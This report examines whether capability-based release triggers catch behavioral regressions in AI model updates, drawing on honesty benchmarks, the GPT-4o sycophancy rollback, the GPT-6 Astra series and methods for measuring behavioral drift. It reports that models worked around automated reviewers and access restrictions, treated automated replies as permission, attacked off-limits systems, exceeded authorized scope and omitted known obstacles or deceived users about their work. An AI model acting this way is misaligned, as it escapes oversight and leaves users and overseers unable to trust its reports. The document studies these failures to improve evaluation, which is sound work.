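Another approach is to compare many existing models and see whether the more capable ones behave better or worse. This is hard to do for honesty because many tests meant to measure it measure knowledge instead. A model that knows more facts makes fewer false statements, even if it is just as willing to lie.

MASK, the honesty test that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 5, avoids this problem. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put a model in a situation that rewards a false statement about some fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. They then ask about the same fact neutrally, three times, to find out what the model believes and whether its answer is stable. They count a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, and an inaccuracy when the neutral answer is wrong.

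The researchers tested 30 models on 1,500 such examples. Grok 2 lied in 63% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. In a subset of 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation with training computation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

So honesty is separate from knowledge but correlated with scale. If larger models tend to lie more under pressure, a capability trigger would prompt a reassessment at some of the right times, such as the launch of a much bigger model, but it would miss an update that made a model of the same size less honest. Ren and colleagues think that design choices and fine-tuning probably explain why some models score higher on honesty, and those are what a point release changes. However, all these models date from early 2025 or before, and the correlation may not hold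 for current ones.

An earlier analysis, *Safetywashing* (2024), examined the same question for safety benchmarks in general and found that scores on about half of them closely tracked general capability. Scores for truthfulness and resistance to fixed adversarial inputs rose with capability. Scores for bias and calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, were only weakly related to it. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy. Developers choosing tests for a release gate should therefore check that the tests don't mainly measure capability. Otherwise, an update that made a model more knowledgeable could raise its truthfulness score and hide a decline in candor.

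Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, offer newer but less direct evidence. They ran nine evaluations on nine models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much of each model's pattern of results was its own rather than common to all of them:

**model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²**

Here r is the correlation, across situations, between a model's results and the average results of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. For capability, r was 98% of c, which gives a share of about 0.04, because mostly the same subjects are hard for different models. On tests of whether agents follow company policies, the share reached about 0.97, so where other models broke the rules barely predicted where a given model would. Sycophancy and MASK had shares in between.

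This suggests that a developer can't infer an agent's behavior from that of similar models and has to test the agent itself. But Blandfort and Pawar measured how behavior varied across situations, not its overall level, and they compared different models rather than successive versions of one. They also found a share of only about 0.10 for reward hacking, which means that the models tend to cheat in the same situations.

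### Tendencies that follow capability

Some bad behavior seems to increase with capability. Bengio and colleagues describe early evidence that more capable models exploit flaws in their feedback more. In work on emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein also found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and how far training on insecure code misaligned it, and of 0.90 for training on medical data. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, while the two models that Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently vulnerable had more than 200 billion each.

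Persistence may be the most important example for agents, because it could raise both the success rate and the number of scope violations. As an invented example, suppose each route an agent tries has a 30% chance of solving the task, and 1 route in 100 involves something the agent has no permission to do. An agent that gives up after two failed routes solves 51% of its tasks and commits about 17 violations per 1,000 tasks. If an update makes it try up to five routes, it solves 83% and commits about 28 violations per 1,000. The extra attempts that make the agent more useful also cause the additional violations, and a developer watching the success rate would notice a large increase.

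Whether that jump counts as a gain in capability depends on the test. A tester who had pushed the old version to keep going until it had tried five routes would already have measured 83%. The update would then appear only as a change in propensity, meaning how hard the agent tries without being told to. So the better a developer's elicitation, the less likely a capability trigger is to catch an update that only makes an agent more persistent. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 occasionally tried to get around restrictions to finish users' tasks, which is consistent with this kind of persistence but doesn't show that persistence was the cause.

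### Which behaviors have moved alone

The evidence that training can change behavior without changing capability is strongest for persona. All five models in the warmth experiment became warmer by the researchers' measure, and human raters agreed. Four of the five kept their scores on both benchmarks.

Sycophancy can also change while capability stays the same. It rose in the warmth experiment, and Domingues and colleagues found that it rose in four models with stable benchmark scores: Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-12B and the two Qwen3 models. Gemma-4-31B, however, became more deceptive without becoming noticeably more sycophantic.

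For honesty, Gemma-4-31B is the best single example. Results for the four models just named are noisier but go in the same direction. MASK also distinguishes willingness to lie from ignorance, but it compares different models, so it can't show what an update does.

The evidence on refusal is older and less consistent. Training on harmless data weakened refusals in two models from 2023. Warmth training did not change them, and in the 2026 experiments average refusal rates fell in some models and rose in others. Refusals can clearly change without a gain in skill, but it is uncertain how easily this happens in current models when nobody is trying to remove refusals.

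These results also depend on what the researchers counted as capability. The two main studies tested knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but not the cyberattack and weapons capabilities that frontier frameworks track. They therefore can't rule out changes in those capabilities, although it would be surprising if training on friendlier conversations taught a model to break into networks.

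### From the laboratory to a point release

The laboratory results probably overstate how far a careful developer's update would shift behavior. Most of these experiments pushed a model toward one aim with one dataset, whereas a commercial developer combines many training signals, some of which reward honesty and safety, and tests the result before launch. Even in the laboratory, safety examples removed more than a third of the most harmful responses in the experiment by Qi and colleagues, and stopping training early prevented most of the misalignment that Schreiber and Goldstein saw. The experiments on emergent misalignment are especially artificial because they used deliberately bad data.

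The warmth experiment is closer to commercial practice. Companies do try to make their models warmer, and one of the models in the experiment was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had repeatedly updated with personality in mind. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that real post-training is more sophisticated than theirs, but they think their setup may have been conservative in one way, because companies building companion apps may train on more intimate and emotional conversations. MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment resembles commercial training in another way, since their model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning on realistic coding tasks.

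There is also some evidence from a commercial product. Kaplan reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. This shows a large change in behavior, but not whether capability also changed.

A point release may well change capability too, because it usually aims to improve both skills and behavior. Updates that change only behavior are probably rarer in practice than in the laboratory. But an update can change capability without setting off a developer's capability trigger, because these triggers require a marked gain. A model could become slightly better at coding and much less honest without setting one off.

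## Would capability triggers have caught recent behavioral failures?

Experiments can show that training can change a model's behavior without changing its capabilities, but we need real updates to see whether developers' rules would have missed such a change. A capability trigger can miss a behavioral fault because the update doesn't set it off, or because the assessment that follows doesn't include a test that would reveal the fault. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI, which has described several of its own failures in detail.

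### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o over April 24 and 25, 2025. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

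The tests before launch gave little warning. Standard evaluations, including those of behavior, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI's published description of intended behavior discouraged it, but the company had no pre-launch test for it. Managers gave the good results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

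The trial with users was probably never going to catch the problem. OpenAI judged such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so the model had been trained to win the kind of approval that the trial measured.

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users.

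A capability trigger would almost certainly not have led to new tests. OpenAI's framework required new tests of an incremental update only after an unexpected jump in capability, and the company's account mentions no such jump. The account also gives no before-and-after scores, so a small change is possible. Even if the trigger had led to new tests, they would have covered dangerous skills and would not have measured flattery.

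Supporters of capability triggers can fairly reply that OpenAI never meant its framework to cover harms like this one, but then some other check has to catch the updates that cause them.

A behavioral trigger might not have worked, because the behavior tests of the time looked good and their scores might not have shifted. Several people did notice something, but OpenAI had no rule for weighing their doubts against good test scores.

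### What became of the pledge

After the rollback, OpenAI pledged to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability, or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It also promised to block launches based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even when user trials looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

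The last promise is the easiest to check. OpenAI did not proactively announce the April 2025 update because it expected the effects to be subtle. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page shows that by the autumn of 2026 the company was publishing separate safety documents for small updates. One of these, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), appeared on October 7 and has sections on deception, obeying restrictions, hallucination and mental health. Another, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has similar sections and covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a point release from later that month. OpenAI therefore tests behavior in point releases as well as in new flagship models.

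No heading in the safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions sycophancy. The closest tests are long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which OpenAI counts how many of the model's messages comply with the company's policies. GPT-6 Astra did better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But a model could praise a hopeless business plan without breaking any policy on mental health. OpenAI may test for that kind of flattery without publishing the results.

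It is also unclear how bad a result has to be before it blocks a launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Instant even though it was less resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI attributed some of the failures to faulty grading, but the rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests for illicit help, which it said it would investigate for future updates. The release didn't strictly break the pledge, which didn't mention jailbreaks, and the new model still did better than a GPT-5 version from the previous October.

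OpenAI tightened its rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company required alignment tests before using Astra internally, with a period of restricted use before wider access. It also published a broad comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, some of which appears below.

| OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an automated reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
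| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace software, with no policy on asking for confirmation | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with the confirmation policy that users get by default | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious misbehavior flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 flags | 34 flags |

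The first three rows show results at the models' highest reasoning setting and without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so they don't show how often ordinary users would see such conduct. They do suggest that Astra behaved much better than its predecessor while being far more capable. Astra was worse in at least one respect. In the simulated coding tasks, it was flagged more often for searching for credentials such as passwords.

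### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison

A government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), obtained a less reassuring result. It gave OpenAI's models difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports how often each model completed a supply chain attack, which means tampering with software that other programs rely on:

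- GPT-5.5: 0% of runs
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3%
- GPT-6 Astra: 29.2%

Astra's rate was more than four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet in OpenAI's test of attacks on off-limits systems, the rate fell from 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra. Both tests gave a model a very hard hacking task and checked whether it would target something it had no permission to access. But OpenAI planted two services as bait, whereas AISI simulated a wider internet. OpenAI acknowledges that its result provides only limited evidence about other tasks.

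Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, was skeptical of the near-zero rates. He said in a comment quoted by the newsletter Transformer that they seemed to indicate "whack-a-mole", with OpenAI covering up specific problems and leaving the underlying drives in place. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to target this test, although it does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in training generally. Either way, a release gate based on OpenAI's test alone would have shown the behavior disappearing completely, although AISI found it to be more common.

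AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, so its rates describe the model rather than the product. GPT-5.5's rate of zero comes from a smaller set of tests. Attack rates also depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's card, published more than three weeks before AISI's own account, includes an early version of the finding. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the task didn't mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when the scope more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%, perhaps because the two figures come from different versions of the test.

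AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the test. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes it correctly spotted inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly concluded that its environment is simulated, the test is weak evidence of what it would do on the real internet. However, in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then acted outside their scope. AISI thinks Astra might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

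Astra also often asked for permission, which the older models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A test that counted only requests for permission would have shown an improvement.

Part of the increase in completed attacks may come from greater skill. AISI's percentages count successes, so they depend on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds when it tries. A model can't complete more attacks than it attempts, so for skill alone to explain Astra's 29.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol would need to have attempted attacks in at least 29.2% of its runs and failed in almost four out of five of those runs.

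The evidence on skill is mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded in 94% of individual network attack tasks and 85% of tasks that involved finding and using software flaws, compared with 100% for Astra in both. That makes such frequent failure seem unlikely. But Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that on a long simulated attack against a company network, Astra succeeded in all 11 uninterrupted runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, though a setup error had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A supply chain attack also has many steps, so GPT-5.6 Sol could have tried often and failed. However, AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often, not just that it finished more attacks, which suggests that propensity rose as well.

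In this case the capability trigger worked, at least at the first point. Astra was plainly more capable, so OpenAI assessed it in full and classified it as Critical in cybersecurity before release. That classification brought behavior into the assessment, because OpenAI says safeguards at the Critical level must protect against unauthorized actions by the model as well as malicious users. OpenAI therefore had AISI's early finding when it released Astra, and it relied on its safeguards and monitoring to contain the risk.

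The earlier increase, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, shows how a capability trigger can fail at the second point. OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, so it would have assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI developed its test for Astra and based it on recent incidents, so a reviewer of GPT-5.6 Sol probably had no similar test. AISI describes finding novel failures, which no earlier model has shown, as an urgent and open problem.

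### GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, the day AISI published its account, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complex jobs on its own, and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished.

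GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior had worsened in two ways. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behavior than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond what the user had authorized without checking first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it sometimes used external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had not quite met the company's bar for staying within scope and for telling users what work it had done.

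Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. A developer that rewards persistence, as in the earlier example, may get more finished tasks and more violations from the same training. The trade-off isn't absolute, though, because GPT-6 Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in both skill and restraint on OpenAI's tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra's capability and behavior both changed, so a capability trigger could well have prompted a review. OpenAI's framework would have required one anyway if the company counted the model as a new frontier model. But a review of capability alone would have given OpenAI little reason to stop the launch, because if the model was at the Critical level, so was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. The problem was how the model used its capabilities, and OpenAI found it by testing the model's behavior.

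It is unclear which rule OpenAI was applying. Jain spoke of a particularly high bar for models that the company releases to users, which sounds like its 2025 pledge. Under that pledge, behavior would be a reason to refuse a release in its own right. But OpenAI also requires a very high standard of alignment from models with Astra's cyber skills, so the decision may have followed from the capability threshold. In that case, behavior mattered because the model was already dangerous, which is close to the middle position's reason for linking behavior reviews to capability thresholds.

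The cancellation is the best evidence that OpenAI meant its pledge, since the company gave up a more useful product because of the product's behavior. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. A week earlier, it had halted training on its most powerful models after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. OpenAI said the halt and the cancellation were separate decisions. One cancellation in these conditions doesn't show what the company would do under less scrutiny.

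### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI kept the base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that the company would use it for later GPT-6 models, look for the root cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior. A model can therefore fail a release gate without the developer losing the base model, which is the most expensive part of the work.

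OpenAI released a successor within two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported on November 17 that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. The company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, with internet access cut off. It also released a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, at the same time.

Capability had risen again, though by how much depends on the test. In an internal test using flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a Spanish-language news report. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Irregular's tests showed no improvement. AISI's simulated company network couldn't show a difference between the two models, because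 GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra had already succeeded in every completed one. A developer relying on either outside test could have concluded that there was no capability gain to trigger a reassessment. By OpenAI's own assessment, GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public release to reach the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

The new models behaved mostly like GPT-6 Astra, but they more often left known obstacles out of their reports on their work. An agent might say that it had finished a data migration, for instance, without mentioning that a third of the records had failed to load. OpenAI said that it was still investigating the cause of these omissions. The new models also resisted jailbreaks less well in early tests. OpenAI partly mitigated this problem by adjusting the models' refusals for high-risk requests, and it accepted that its stricter limits would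 make them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work.

OpenAI could detect this regression because it was looking for it. Both OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the October document on GPT-6 Sol and Luna have a section called "Blocker Deception", apparently about whether a model conceals what stood in its way. The corresponding part of the original GPT-6 Astra card covered only deception in coding tasks and a broken search tool.

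Yet the omissions resemble one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was poor reporting to the user about the work done. This time the company disclosed the problem and went ahead with the release. The new fault may have been much milder, and GPT-6.2 Astra apparently stayed within its authorized scope about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But the public can't compare the two decisions without knowing how much worse than its predecessor OpenAI allows a model to be. The company had no test for the fault in April 2025, and by November 2026 it had one but still hadn't published a limit.

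### Changes under the same name

In all of these cases, a developer or an invited tester examined a version they knew was new. Users often don't know that the version has changed, so some researchers have tried to detect drift from outside by repeating the same questions over time.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou made the best-known early attempt to measure changes in a model's behavior in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, which were available under dated names, so they knew the model had changed. Its accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of sensitive questions it answered fell from 21% to 5%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

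Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers. The March model nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June model nearly always answered that it was not, so a change in the usual answer looked like a loss of arithmetic ability. The programming result was similarly misleading, since the June model had started to put formatting marks around its code that stopped it from running directly. An automatic trigger based on these scores would have reported a large loss of capability when much of the change was in behavior. The reported change would also have been in the wrong direction, because developers' triggers are designed to detect gains.

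The reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in ChatGPT-5 concerns the kind of long conversation that matters most for users' welfare. A capability trigger would have missed this reversal unless the model had also become much more capable.

Outsiders have more trouble explaining a change in behavior when the developer hasn't confirmed an update. If a researcher gets different answers from the same model name in March and May, the company may have silently changed the model, but it may instead have edited the system prompt, changed a content filter or sent some questions to a cheaper model. If the researcher uses another AI model to grade the answers, that model may have changed instead. Running an unchanged open-weight model through the same procedure on both dates would help, because a shift in its scores would point to a fault in the measurement. But even a well-controlled result shows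 only that the product now behaves differently, not whether the developer retrained the model.

The cause may not matter much to users, since a system prompt that makes a chatbot give worse advice is as harmful as new training with the same effect. But a rule that applies only to modified models depends on the cause, and an outside test can't prove that the model was modified. Documents like those OpenAI now publishes for small updates make such tests more useful, because researchers can match a shift in behavior to a dated change.

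### The cases side by side

The table gives the answers for each case. The entries on rules apply OpenAI's April 2025 framework as written, except in the 2023 case, which came before the company had published a framework.

| Case | Change in capability | Change in behavior | What the rules required | What caught the problem | Would a capability trigger have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Unclear | Answered fewer sensitive questions and formatted code differently | No framework yet | Outside researchers | Probably not |
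| GPT-4o, April 2025 | No reported jump | Much more sycophantic | No new assessment | Early use and user feedback, after some testers had voiced doubts | No |
| ChatGPT-5, over two months | Unknown | Balance of harmful and helpful behavior reversed | No new assessment without a significant capability gain | Outside researchers | Only if capability had also jumped |
| GPT-6 Astra, compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | Large gain in cyber skills | Better on most of OpenAI's tests, worse on AISI's | Full assessment | AISI's test, before release | Yes, but only because the assessment included behavior |
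| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Better at complex tasks | More deception and more scope violations | Assessment, if OpenAI counted it as a new frontier model | OpenAI's internal tests | It could have prompted a review, but capability results alone would not have stopped the launch |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement | Omitted known obstacles more often | Full assessment | OpenAI's tests, before a release that went ahead | Yes, but only because the assessment included behavior |

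## Can a behavioral shift be measured well enough to act as a trigger?

A behavioral trigger must fire when, and only when, a model's behavior has really changed. This is hard to achieve because test results can vary for other reasons. OpenAI and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra for much the same fault and got opposite results, and even an unchanged model gives different answers from one run to the next. A developer needs to know how much of a measured shift is noise, how small a shift its tests can detect, and whether the tests resemble real use.

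### Checking the test before trusting it

Kaplan, a lecturer at Stanford, published a method in October 2026 that treats a behavior test like a laboratory scale, which someone must check before relying on its readings. He tried it on two open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such phase. The method has five steps:

1. **Write the questions.** Kaplan wrote 30 questions about self-interest (whether a model turns down resources or autonomy that its task doesn't require) and 30 about accepting human oversight. Another AI model wrote six versions of each. He added 35 harmful requests from an existing benchmark.
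2. **Score the answers.** A separate model sorts each reply into a category, such as seeking the extra resource, declining it or hedging. Only declining counts as aligned. Drift is the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points.
3. **Compare the model with itself.** Every version answers every question twice. The true difference between the two runs is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan calls this a null test.
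4. **Create drift of known strength.** He fine-tuned both models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing some of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The harmful share ranged from none to all.
5. **Put a bound on "no change".** When the test finds no drift, Kaplan reports how large a drift it could have missed. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval.

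In 40 null tests on self-interest, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40, as expected by chance. A developer that had skipped these tests might have mistaken a 3-point difference for a real shift.

The bound matters because finding no significant change is different from showing that nothing changed, as Kaplan stressed in an earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). A developer that wanted a quiet launch could test the model on very few questions and truthfully report no significant change. If it also had to report a bound, the bound would be very wide, which would reveal how small the test was.

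With 30 questions per trait, a drift in self-interest had to reach about 3 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time in Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in Llama and in Qwen with reasoning off. For harmful requests, the drift had to reach 11 to 23 points. Halving these thresholds takes four times as many questions. A better judge would barely help, since most of the noise came from the models' randomness. So a test of this size would catch a jump in flattery from 30% to 45% of conversations, but not a rise in unauthorized actions from 0.6% to 1.7%.

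### Drift that the usual tests missed

In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested Qwen on seven traits after training it entirely on harmful advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points. When he repeated the test with new questions, the self-interest score worsened by 12 points, which was still clearly significant. Averaging across traits had hidden this change, so a trigger needs a separate limit for each trait.

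Reasoning hid even more. The table gives Qwen's drift on self-interest, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on (points) | Reasoning off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

At the 75% dose, the test with reasoning on showed no significant drift, with a tight bound of 3 points either way. That was correct for the setting Kaplan had tested, but the same model was 30 points less aligned with reasoning off. Its measured internal activity had also moved most of the way toward that of the fully harmful version. About 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, hid roughly four-fifths of the drift at this dose.

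The model doesn't appear to have been scheming, since its written reasoning was aligned about as often as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, or that reasoning allows its original safety training to take effect again. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a developer should test an update at every reasoning setting it offers and treat a change in the default setting as an update too.

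Kaplan compared each model trained on harmful data with one trained on correct advice, deliberately subtracting the effect of training on correct advice. This baseline suits a study of harmful data better than a decision about a launch. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, though Kaplan had not planned these comparisons in advance. Users would experience the whole change, so a developer should compare its update with the version already on the market.

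The study covers only two small models, three traits and chat, and Kaplan induced the drift himself, so it can't show how well the method would work on a company's ordinary update. Most doses had a single training run. Readings of the same model varied by up to 3 points between servers, about the size of the smallest drift the test could detect.

There is some evidence that evaluations can detect behavioral changes between commercial releases. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 all dropped the tests embedded in a Rust program, while Opus 4.6 kept all 28. All four could write correct Rust, so the change was in how they treated the tests. A shift from keeping none of the tests to keeping all of them is clear without a power calculation, but the statistics matter for smaller changes.

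### Placing a propensity on a scale

Kaplan's percentages depend on which questions he asked. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues try to avoid this problem by placing each propensity on a fixed scale from −3 to +3. In their formula, described earlier, a model is likely to succeed at a task only if its propensity lies between a lower and an upper limit. GPT-4.1 sets those limits for each question using a written description of each level of the scale.

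For example, take the tendency to answer without enough knowledge, which they call ultracrepidarianism. Suppose one question tolerates any level up to +1 and another any level from −1 upward. A model that gets the first right and the second wrong is probably below −1, meaning that it is too hesitant. With a few hundred questions, a program can find the level θ that best explains the whole pattern of successes and failures. It maximizes

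**Σ [y log P(θ) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(θ))]**

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and P(θ) is the formula's predicted probability of success on that question.

To check the method, the researchers used system prompts to push 12 models to seven levels on four traits. The measured level usually tracked the instructed one closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 for most combinations of model and trait. But Nemotron's measured introversion barely followed the instructions. When the researchers told OpenAI's o1 to be extremely cautious about answering, the estimate was −13.68, give or take 393, so a trigger that ignored the uncertainty would have fired on a meaningless result.

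They also tested whether knowing a model's propensities as well as its capabilities helps predict what it will get right. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. On benchmarks the predictor had not seen, adding propensities raised AUROC by 0.019, or about two more correct rankings per hundred pairs. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.0068) and appeared in 10 of 12 models. On benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

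This modestly supports measuring propensities separately. But the benchmarks included exams such as the SAT and the LSAT, where a model's character can make little difference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more when agents work on long tasks, but they haven't tested that.

Romero and colleagues have since extended the approach to 28 propensities, including risk aversion, need for power and Machiavellianism, with 8,376 questions written by an AI model. A second model assigned limits to the questions without seeing the intended ones. It matched them exactly in 30.5% of cases and came within one level at both ends in 83.2%. This agreement shows that the two models interpreted the descriptions similarly, but nobody has established whether the limits are correct. The researchers have not yet used the questions to estimate any AI system's propensities, so the battery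 is not yet a basis for launch decisions.

### Counting changed outcomes

A much simpler measure comes from Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a framework for judging deployed AI systems. A developer gives the old and new versions the same requests, notes the type of outcome each time (such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person), and calculates

**drift = share of requests whose outcome differs between versions**

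Comparing the two versions request by request can reveal changes that cancel out in an average. Suppose the old version refuses 50 of 1,000 requests. The new version also refuses 50, but it answers 30 that the old one refused and refuses 30 that the old one answered. The refusal rate is the same, but the drift is 6% because 60 decisions changed. This matters a great deal if the 30 newly answered requests are for attack code.

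The measure has two limitations, which Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration, so someone has to read the requests whose outcomes changed. It also misses changes in the content of an answer if the type of outcome stays the same. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which passed OpenAI's tests in April 2025, answered people just as its predecessor had, only with more praise. If all answers were in one category, the drift would have been close to zero. A developer could split that category into answers that point out a flaw and answers that don't, but it would have to suspect flattery first.

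Randomness also makes behavioral shifts hard to measure. If a model refuses a borderline request 10% of the time, two runs of the same version will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Kaplan notes that in the best-known study of changes in ChatGPT, repeated runs of the same version differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. A 5% difference between versions might therefore be due to randomness alone, so a developer should first measure how often repeated runs of the old version differ.

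*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that makes similar comparisons for text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. The tool runs every version on a fixed set of test questions and flags a regression when a change passes a preset threshold. In a pilot with four model versions, it flagged 16 regressions in 81 comparisons, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Classifiers are an easy case because each output is a single label, whereas a person or another model has to interpret a chat model's answers.

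### How many questions a trigger needs

Suppose a model states a guess as fact in 2% of answers, and the developer wants to know if an update raises that to 4%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains how to plan such comparisons for language models. For a simple rate, the usual approximation is

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²**

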